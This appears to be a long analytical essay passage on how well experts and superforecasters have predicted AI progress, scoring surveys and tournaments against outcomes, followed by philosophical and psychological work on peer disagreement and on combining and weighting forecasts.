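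AI had already met some of those milestones. The AI Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something that had already happened. But that would not explain their forecasts for five more milestones that ChatGPT met, since it came out about three months after the survey ended. The median forecasts for these had been four, five, five, nine and ten years.

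Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable for the difficulty of the task, whatever the year. Someone who thinks writing an essay is moderately hard may answer "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022. If essay-writing AI arrives in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five. If everyone had answered this way, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. If respondents had forecast fixed dates and learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved. The median change was three years, halfway between the two.

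This weakens Levermore's finding, because the 2016 group's good score on overall pace may be largely due to the year in which AI Impacts asked the question.

### The ten-year forecasts come due

The other group of 2016 respondents estimated each task's chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The medians that AI Impacts published add up to 12.9 expected successes out of 32 tasks. No complete scoring like Levermore's seems to exist for this date, so the actual number of successes is uncertain, but the outcomes for a few tasks are clear.

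Levermore thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released soon after his article, could write the school essay. The status of two mathematics milestones has also changed. One was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, and the other was to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. The 2016 respondents gave each a 5% chance within ten years. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November 2026, slightly after the ten-year mark but within the extra year that Levermore's reading of "feasible" allows. Whether AI has met the theorem milestone is arguable, because it also requires an AI to choose its own theorems, but AI plainly has the mathematical ability the milestone describes.

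With these three, AI has reached at least 13 of the 32 milestones, which already matches the total the experts expected. The total would be higher if judges also accepted candidates such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person or reading a text aloud as well as a voice actor. The two mathematics forecasts would add a large error under any scoring method. Each missed by 0.95, a squared error of 0.90, so together they add 0.056 to the average over all 32 tasks.

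The 2022 respondents were closer on mathematics. They moved the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of success from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam competition, and from 2066 to 2037 for the theorems. Even the 2037 forecast now looks about ten years too late.

### Tournaments and the XPT

Between December 2018 and December 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field, ran a tournament with 100 questions about AI. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), participants made about 2,700 predictions, and their average Brier score on the questions resolved by then was 0.146. Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so this result doesn't show that the participants were better forecasters than the researchers who scored 0.21.

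Comparing forecasters with a simple rule, such as Laplace's, on the same questions is more informative. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo did this for 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule by an average of 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about it.

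The first clear sign that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress came from tournaments that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran from 2021 to 2023. Participants forecast AI scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, and that the actual results fell at the extreme upper end of what they had thought possible.

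The XPT of 2022 repeated the test with more people. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends, 38 of which had resolved by 2025. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI.

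| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off. The evidence in favour of the experts is closer to that of a single question, where the ratio is between about 2 and 4, than to the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying all four ratios. Multiplying them would be valid only if the questions were independent, and one surprise, the speed at which language models improved, explains all four results.

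Over all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. A general optimism about technology would explain both results, so the experts' better AI forecasts are weak evidence that they understand AI better.

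Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute notes that many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, which favors such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Grace and colleagues had hoped that experts would use regular trends to forecast AI, but in this tournament extending the trend alone did at least as well as the experts.

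### What forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025, made about a year earlier, with the results.

| Measure | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
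|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
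| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* records the same mistake in the group's own scenario. The respondents' Cybench forecasts were 20 points too low. Some did not extend the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

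The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because they started from an outdated figure. The three companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Even from that base, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected within a year would have given at most $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. People who expected AI to arrive very soon were about right on test scores, but their sales forecasts were much too low.

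Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. This suggests that the respondents with early dates were not simply hyping AI's near future, but the survey doesn't show that they understood its long-term future either.

### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

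LEAP's panelists made the most recent forecasts of this kind, and results have already overtaken several of them. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them, so some of the jump may be luck.

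In April and May 2026, the panelists forecast AI's time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate. At the start of the survey, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours on software tasks at an 80% success rate. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that more than seven months of the year remained.

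The same experts gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters put that date at 2028 and the public at 2037. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, and the Mythos result was itself a doubling. All three forecasts again look too slow, although this time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts.

These cases have the opposite selection effect to lists of failed AGI predictions. A forecast that AI will reach some score by 2030 can be proved too slow at any time, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030 is over. A list of overtaken LEAP forecasts will therefore contain only underestimates, even if the panel has no bias. The XPT questions and the AI Digest survey are better evidence because they mostly resolved on fixed dates.

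### The Riemann hypothesis and the small print

In August and September 2025, 277 LEAP experts estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less for 2040, and a tenth gave 10% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, appeared fourteen months after the survey closed.

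However, a proof alone would not resolve the panel's question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Clay institute must also recognise the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If people helped with the proof, five specialists would have to agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

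A proof from November 2026 cannot meet the two-year condition before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Panelists who thought an AI proof was near and gave 2027 a high chance will then score worse than those who thought it was generations away. Even the 2030 question could resolve as "no", since the Clay institute took about seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture.

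For this reason, a low forecast for 2030 may reflect the rules rather than doubts about AI. The 2040 forecasts are more informative because they leave plenty of time for recognition. If the 2040 question resolves as "yes", the squared gap between forecast and outcome will be 0.16 for the median expert and 0.49 for a panelist who answered 30%.

Some experts with low forecasts relied on a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, and some of the problems were more than a century old. Like the rate for Davidson's mathematical conjectures, this base rate described people working without AI. Others with low forecasts argued that language models could not produce new concepts, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis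 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one within a year or a year and a half. Mayland said this claim influenced his forecast more than anything else.

The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has stricter conditions, including that the AI must work independently. Its median forecast was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered.

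### Does short-range skill carry over?

These results suggest that most experts and superforecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress in language, code and mathematics, at least since 2021. How much sense it makes to move AGI dates earlier in response depends first on which event the dates are for.

HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so its date depends on the slowest kind of progress. The 2016 experts were too optimistic about robots, which a correction based on mathematics benchmarks would ignore. The underestimates are more relevant to LEAP's AGI date, which excludes physical work. But that date is for whole occupations, while most of the scored questions have been about short, self-contained problems with checkable answers.

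Alexander warns against casually correcting forecasts for bias. He observes that people who expect AI soon and people who expect it late each see bias only in the other side. Many forecasters have already adjusted for these biases, so anyone who adjusts again replaces their considered judgement with a quick guess. This is a good argument against correcting by instinct, but a weaker one against correcting for an error that repeated tests have measured in the same direction.

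A better use of scores would be to identify people who forecast well in the short run and give their long-range dates more weight. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly for this purpose. They point to a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, which identified people who reliably beat the baselines. But they call extending such track records to long-range questions an open problem. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long range.

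The XPT was designed partly to test whether accurate people hold different views about the distant future. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about the long-run threat from AI. A link between accuracy and either view could have shown whom to believe, but the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people with early and late HLMI dates scored about the same. These results show that the most accurate forecasters so far do not share a view that others could adopt, though short-range skill may still be relevant to arrival dates.

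Metaculus users have a solid record on yes-or-no questions about the next year, and the site gives more weight to those who have been right before. Their forecast of a date decades away has been much less stable. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the forecast date for an AI that could pass a set of human tests, including the SAT and a conversation test, moved from 2055 to 2033. It then drifted about 15 years later, before moving earlier again around April 2022. Several users credited the second move to an earlier date to a Google paper on a larger language model. That paper mostly confirmed what earlier research had predicted, and an expected result should not change a forecast much.

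The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. One of them is close to a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because it depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91), which is hardly any evidence.

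## Arguments about departing from the consensus

Forecasters' scores on short-range questions have not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, so a forecaster who disagrees with most others must decide how far to move toward their view before anyone can check who is right. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, while a panel of 300 experts gives it 10%. She has read the panel's reasons and still finds her own more convincing.

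### The equal-weight view

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) argues that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. Elga counts someone as your peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be wrong when you disagree. In his main example, two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a close horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other that Horse B did. Elga says each should then think she is 50% likely to be right.

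Suppose instead that the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would be more than 99.99% sure that she had been right more often than her friend, without learning the result of any race. Elga finds it absurd that she could learn she is the better judge just by counting disagreements.

The simplest way to give two probabilities equal weight is to average them. If the forecaster treats the whole panel as one peer, her 50% and its 10% become 30%. Elga's version is more flexible. Under it, the forecaster's confidence that she is right should equal the chance she would have given herself before thinking the question through, taking into account the circumstances of the disagreement. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates a share of $28 while the other calculates $280, the first can keep her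 answer, because she would have said in advance that a friend with an absurd answer had probably made a mistake. The same rule lets the forecaster defer heavily to someone she considers a better judge.

The usual objection to giving peers' opinions equal weight is that it would force people to give up their opinions on every controversial subject. Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions, so she does not expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about abortion.

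Disagreements about AGI dates also involve disagreements about related questions. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree about whether benchmarks measure real progress, so by Elga's reasoning each could give the other's date little weight. The equal-weight view would then give forecasters little reason to revise their dates where they are furthest apart. But unlike Ann and Beth, forecasters can score short-range forecasts without first agreeing about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people with early and late dates scored about the same, which gives each side a reason, independent of the dispute, to treat the other as roughly its equal.

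### Whether the original evidence still counts

The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks the equal-weight view ignores evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), he imagines two peers who study the same facts and assign a hypothesis probabilities of 80% and 20%, when the facts support 20%. Under the equal-weight view both move to 50%, and it makes no difference that one of them read the facts correctly. In another case the facts support 30%, but the peers say 70% and 90%. They compromise on 80% and now seem entitled to that confidence, although both misjudged the evidence.

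Kelly proposes that people should weigh the original evidence and others' opinions together, so even someone who is right should not ignore what others think. If a mathematician proves a conjecture and every colleague she consults independently calls the proof unsound, she should become less confident, even though the proof is sound. But a real proof is such strong evidence that one doubtful colleague should lower her confidence only a little. Colleagues' opinions count for more when the original evidence is weaker or more of them judge it independently.

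The difficulty with Kelly's view is that the person who misread the facts also thinks she read them correctly. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen therefore defends a principle he calls Independence, under which you should not judge how reliable someone's opinion is by relying on the reasoning that led you to disagree with it. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a whole field of experts by reasoning that her own view is true and so theirs must be false.

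Christensen also replies to Kelly's two cases, arguing that moving toward a peer is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's disagreement, but does not repair earlier mistakes. The two people who compromise on 80% are still unreasonable, because they misread the facts to begin with. He compares disagreement to a drug trial in which a volunteer has a 50% chance of having taken a pill that ruins algebraic reasoning without the taker noticing. A bystander who solves the same algebra problem as the volunteer can ignore this, but the volunteer should doubt his answer even if he took the placebo and solved the problem perfectly.

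The two views differ less on AGI dates than they seem to. Nobody has anything like a proof, so under either view the forecaster at 50% should move considerably toward the panel's estimate. Independence limits the reasons she can give for not moving. She can discount the panel because its members answered quickly or before an important result came out, but not because they fail to see that AI will soon speed up its own development, if that is the point in dispute.

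Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, applies the equal-weight view to itself. Many philosophers reject the view, so anyone who holds it should become less confident in it. Christensen accepted part of this argument in an interview with the philosophy site 3:16 AM, joking that he was probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". Conciliationism is the general position that disagreement should change people's views substantially. Milder versions have the same problem, and only someone who gives no weight to disagreement avoids it entirely. That position is hard to defend in cases such as your watch disagreeing with every clock in the station.

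### Why agreement need not lie in the middle

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that people often cite against stubborn forecasters. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and revise them correctly as they learn. If both know each other's current probability for an event, both know that they both know, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

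But when the forecaster and the panel combine their evidence, the right forecast can be higher than either of theirs. Suppose both started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She then saw evidence 19 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't, which brought her to even odds, or 50%. The panel saw separate evidence that was 2.1 times as likely if AGI arrives by then, which brought it to 10%. Once they announce their numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The combined odds are 1/19 × 19 × 2.1, or 2.1 to 1, so both should now say 68%.

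The right combination therefore depends on what each side has seen.

| Situation | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| The panel has correctly weighed everything she knows and more | 10% |
| Both saw the same evidence and are equally likely to have misread it | about 25–30% |
| She has correctly weighed everything the panel knows and more | 50% |
| Each saw entirely separate evidence, starting from 5% | 68% |

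Christensen makes a similar point about two peers who are 92% and 91% confident in the same answer. Each had lowered her confidence in case she had made a mistake. When they learn that they agree, both can reasonably become more than 92% confident, whereas averaging would lower the first peer's confidence.

Aumann's proof requires strong assumptions. Both people must know that they share a starting point and that both revise by the rules of probability. They must also never learn anything false, and always know what they know. If any of these assumptions fails, honest people can go on disagreeing. AGI forecasters do not share a starting point, since Davidson thought reasonable first-trial probabilities ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Two forecasters at the ends of that range could study the same facts and still give different dates. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to adopt the consensus,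 though a forecaster who disagrees can use it to ask which assumption has failed in her case.

### Strong modesty and its critics

Some people go further than Elga and argue for strong epistemic modesty, the view that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any other equally reliable person, and for much less than an expert's. In their main argument, they imagine an outsider who knows only that two equally reliable people have given estimates of 80% and 40%. The outsider would say 60%, and neither of the two has a better reason than the outsider to favour her own number. The person who said 80% cannot count her arguments as extra evidence, because her estimate is already based on them.

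Modest forecasters look for the people best placed to answer a question, adopt their view if they agree and stay uncertain if they don't. If someone objects that the experts are biased or careless, modest forecasters reply that this doesn't show she is more reliable, and that the same biases may affect her. If she has evidence that the experts lack, modest forecasters think she should show it to the experts and see whether they change their minds.

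It can be hard to decide who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives might have said that a bomb thousands of times as powerful as existing ones was impossible, while physicists on the atomic bomb project knew otherwise. For AGI, the candidates include AI researchers, superforecasters and the staff of AI companies. People from different professions on the LEAP panel mostly gave similar forecasts, but company leaders gave much earlier dates, so the choice of experts can make a large difference to the forecast.

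Critics also object that people who defer to the consensus ignore what they know about themselves. Most dreamers believe they are awake. If about a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occurred in dreams, and you considered only that you believe you are awake, you would have to give a 33% chance that you are asleep now. You can do better by using all the details of your experience, even though dreamers misuse the same method. Similarly, critics say, a person who has practised forecasting and checked her results may reasonably trust her own judgment more than that of the average person who feels confident.

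Another argument for departing from the consensus is that whole fields can go wrong when nobody gains by correcting them. This applies to AGI surveys, whose respondents answer quickly and receive no reward for accuracy.

Defenders of modesty can accept most of this. Some people, such as superforecasters, can learn from their results that they forecast better than average. But most people who think they have spotted an expert error are wrong, and forecasters who publish a date for AGI usually have no better incentives than survey respondents. In the XPT, the median of everyone's forecasts was also more accurate than the typical expert or superforecaster.

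### Combining the numbers

A forecaster who decides to move toward the consensus can average her probability with it or take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two odds, or 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%.

To give herself a quarter of the weight, she raises her own odds to the power 1/4 and the panel's to the power 3/4 and multiplies them:

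1^(1/4) × (1/9)^(3/4) ≈ 0.19, a probability of about 16%.

A plain average with the same weights gives 20%. The methods differ more when one side is very confident. For forecasts of 50% and 0.1%, the plain average is about 25%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 3%. If anyone says 0%, the odds method gives 0% regardless of the other forecasts. The odds method suits people who have thought carefully about their low probabilities, which few survey respondents have done.

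The choice of weight matters even more. A modest forecaster facing 300 experts might give herself a weight of 1/301, which would produce 10.1%, almost exactly the panel's answer. Elga accepts this kind of result. He holds that if 99 peers have independently worked out an arithmetic problem and all disagree with you, you should trust their answer.

Much depends on the word "independently". Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves the errors that everyone shares. Suppose that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If one expert's error has variance *s*², the average of *n* experts has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent experts would have variance *s*² divided by their number, so the panel is worth

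*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. For 300 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 300/90.7, or about 3.3.

| Experts on the panel | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding experts soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from 300 people to 3,000 has almost no effect.

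Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI dates before AGI arrives, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. Both groups in the XPT were surprised in the same direction on all four AI questions. The wording of a survey question can also shift a whole sample's answers by decades, and adding respondents does not remove that error. Kelly notes that most philosophers of one generation who trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. He concludes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

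If the forecaster is as reliable as one panelist and her errors are unrelated to the panel's, her weight should be 1/4.3, or 23%, which is close to the 25% weight that gave 16%. But if she has read the same papers and made the same assumptions as the panelists, she is just another panel member, and her weight falls back to 1/301. The calculation also applies to people who expect AGI soon. Ten friends who reached the same early date by discussing it together may count as only two or three independent forecasters.

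### Who has to prove what

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, responded to the common argument that forecasters with unusual views bear the burden of proof. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He argued that his forecast contradicted no expert consensus, because no field of experts studied the question. AI researchers had given similar dates in surveys, but he doubted that they had thought hard about them. He also compared relying only on AI researchers for these forecasts to relying on oil or solar companies to forecast climate change.

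When forecasts are probabilities, the burden of proof is the strength of evidence needed to justify moving from a reasonable starting point. Karnofsky used Davidson's estimates as one starting point. The last column below shows the odds on Karnofsky's forecast divided by the odds on Davidson's.

| By | Davidson's central estimate | Karnofsky's forecast | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
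| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 times |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 6.7 times |
| 2100 | 20% | about 67% | 8 times |

His forecast for 2060 is justified only if the specific evidence about AI is 6.7 times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. That requires substantial evidence, but not an extraordinary amount. Someone who starts from a much lower probability would need far more evidence to reach the same forecast, and the argument would then be about the starting probability.

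Karnofsky also imagined a sceptic who finds the discussion small, insular and suspiciously flattering to its participants, and who wants to wait for a mature field with hundreds of experts. He shared the worry but gave three reasons not to wait. First, preparation takes time, as it did with the COVID-19 pandemic. Second, publishing the case is the best way to attract someone who can refute it. Third, a person who always waits for consensus can never be among the first to notice anything important.

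These are good reasons to investigate an idea and prepare for it, but they do not make it more probable. Karnofsky was somewhat reassured that his colleagues and outside reviewers had found no fatal flaw. That is weaker evidence if the people who examined the argument most closely shared an outlook, and Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports he relied on. Researchers have since forecast earlier dates than he did. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 13 years before his date for transformative AI.

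### Two numbers instead of one

Suppose a forecaster moves from 50% to 16% after weighing other people's opinions. Her independent impression, based on her own evidence, is still 50%, while her all-things-considered view is 16%. She should plan on 16%, but others need the 50% figure if they want to combine her forecast with theirs.

Suppose three equally reliable forecasters speak in turn. Their impressions are 50%, 10% and 10%. Each averages her own impression with the numbers she has already heard and reports only the result.

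| Forecaster | Independent impression | What she reports |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 10% | 30% |
| Third | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 23% | 37% |

The average of the impressions is 23%, but the average of the reports is 37%. Although everyone tried to give equal weight to the others, the first forecaster's opinion has two thirds of the total weight, because it is also part of the other two reports, and the third forecaster's has only a ninth. The listener also hears three people say 30% or more, when two of them privately lean toward 10%.

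Forecasts about AI can double-count opinions. Many LEAP panelists who expected AI to soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem relied on Demis Hassabis's prediction. Their forecasts partly repeat his, so averaging them with his would count his opinion twice.

Reporting both an independent impression and an estimate that accounts for other people's views also lets a forecaster pursue an unpopular idea without relying on it entirely. If everyone adopted the consensus, nobody would produce the new evidence that could correct it. However, journalists may quote whichever number is more striking, and an impression is never fully independent when forecasters read one another's work. Still, separating the two imperfectly is better than publishing a single date that may or may not already account for other forecasters' views.

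### What to ask of a departure

A forecaster who departs from the consensus should first ask whether she has evidence that the others lack. If she has only read the same public benchmark results differently, she should move a long way toward them. If she has used an unreleased model, she may have a reason to keep her own estimate. Elga compares this to someone who has secretly seeded the clouds and then hears a trusted weather forecaster give a 5% chance of rain. She should believe what the weather forecaster would say if he knew about the seeding. Similarly, if a panel answered in April, the AI forecaster should estimate what its members would say now. She should do so cautiously, because people tend to overrate their own discoveries and assume that others would find them just as persuasive.

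A forecaster should also check that other forecasters are predicting the same event before averaging their dates. Averaging a 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher with a 2050 forecast for AGI on general sale doesn't estimate when either will arrive.

Her record matters too, because it is evidence about her reliability that doesn't depend on the dispute. It should include every time she departed from the consensus, not only the famous successes. Suppose the consensus gave each of her unusual claims a 10% chance, and 30% of them came true. Her support then triples the chance that a claim is true, so people should listen to her. But she is still wrong about 70% of these claims, so she should not be confident in the next one. Good scores on short-range forecasts are weaker evidence about her AGI dates, because the XPT found almost no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views.

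Finally, a forecaster who departs from the consensus should ask whether the same reasoning would have failed in the past. Many of the old predictors in Armstrong and Sotala's data expected AI once computers matched the brain in some respect, so a forecaster who relies on computing power alone needs to explain what has changed. People who expect AGI late have to answer the same question. Some LEAP experts doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem because they thought language models could not produce new concepts, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November 2026. Deciding which old arguments resemble the new one is a form of the reference-class problem, and it is safer to choose them before looking up how they turned out.

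## Experiments on advice, averaging and open discussion

Those arguments concern how a forecaster should respond to disagreement. Psychologists have also measured how people do respond, usually by asking a participant a question, showing her someone else's answer and letting her revise her own. The weight she gives the advice is how far she moves toward it, as a fraction of the gap between her first answer and the advice. If she first says 1900, sees 1850 and settles on 1885, she has moved 15 of the 50 years, a weight of 0.3.

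### How far people move

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found in three studies that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They called this egocentric discounting. They also found that people quickly form a view of how good an adviser is, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw another student's estimate for each event and answered again, with a small bonus for every answer with a below-average error. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the participants, so moving about halfway toward the advice would have been sensible. On average, participants moved only 27% of the way, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than halfway.

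The advice still cut the average error by 20%, from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated that raising the weight on every answer by 0.17, to match the best average weight, would have cut the remaining error by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. For two equally good judges, consulting each other matters much more than choosing exactly the right weight.

In Yaniv's second study, 48 people answered 24 such questions, and a computer picked advice that was close to, further from or very far from each person's first answer. Yaniv split the participants into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on their first answers.

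| Participants | Weight on near advice | Weight on intermediate advice | Weight on far advice | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 35 and 33 years |
| Less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 64 and 47 years |

The people who knew more gave the least weight to the opinions furthest from their own. This is partly reasonable, since someone who knows the period well can suspect that an adviser who is a century off has made a mistake. But it means informed people learn least from those who disagree with them most. If the forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 behaved like them, a panel's estimate of 10% would move her only to 43%, while averaging the two estimates would move her to 30%.

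Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but see only the other person's number. He also considered whether people stick to an answer to avoid looking inconsistent, but his participants typed their answers in private and never had to defend them. Forecasters who have published an AGI date have to defend it, so they may discount other people's dates even more than his students did.

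People also respond too little to the number of advisers. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (2007), Yaniv and Milyavsky gave participants two, four or eight opinions. Participants gave these opinions about the same total weight each time. If the participant and the advisers are equally reliable and independent, that weight should rise from 67% with two advisers to 89% with eight.

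Yaniv et al. (2012) found that people who saw others' estimates before forming an opinion were more accurate and less confident than people who answered first. This conflicts with the advice that forecasters should record an independent impression. Someone who wants only their own best answer may do better to look at other people's forecasts first, but if everyone does this, the group has no independent impressions to average.

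### Choosing one opinion

An average weight of about 0.3 on advice can give the wrong idea of what individuals do. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) describes an experiment by Soll and Larrick in which people kept their own answer 36% of the time, switched to the adviser's 10% of the time, and moved roughly halfway only 17.5% of the time. People often try to pick the better answer instead of combining the two.

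Averaging estimates is usually safer than choosing one. Larrick and Soll (2006) explain this by bracketing, which happens when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, and two forecasters had said 2030 and 2060. Their errors are 10 and 20 years, so picking one at random gives an average error of 15 years. The average of their estimates, 2045, is off by only five. If they had said 2050 and 2060, their errors would still be 10 and 20 years, but the average of their estimates would be off by 15, no better than a random pick. Averaging therefore never does worse than a random pick does on average, and it does better whenever the estimates bracket the truth.

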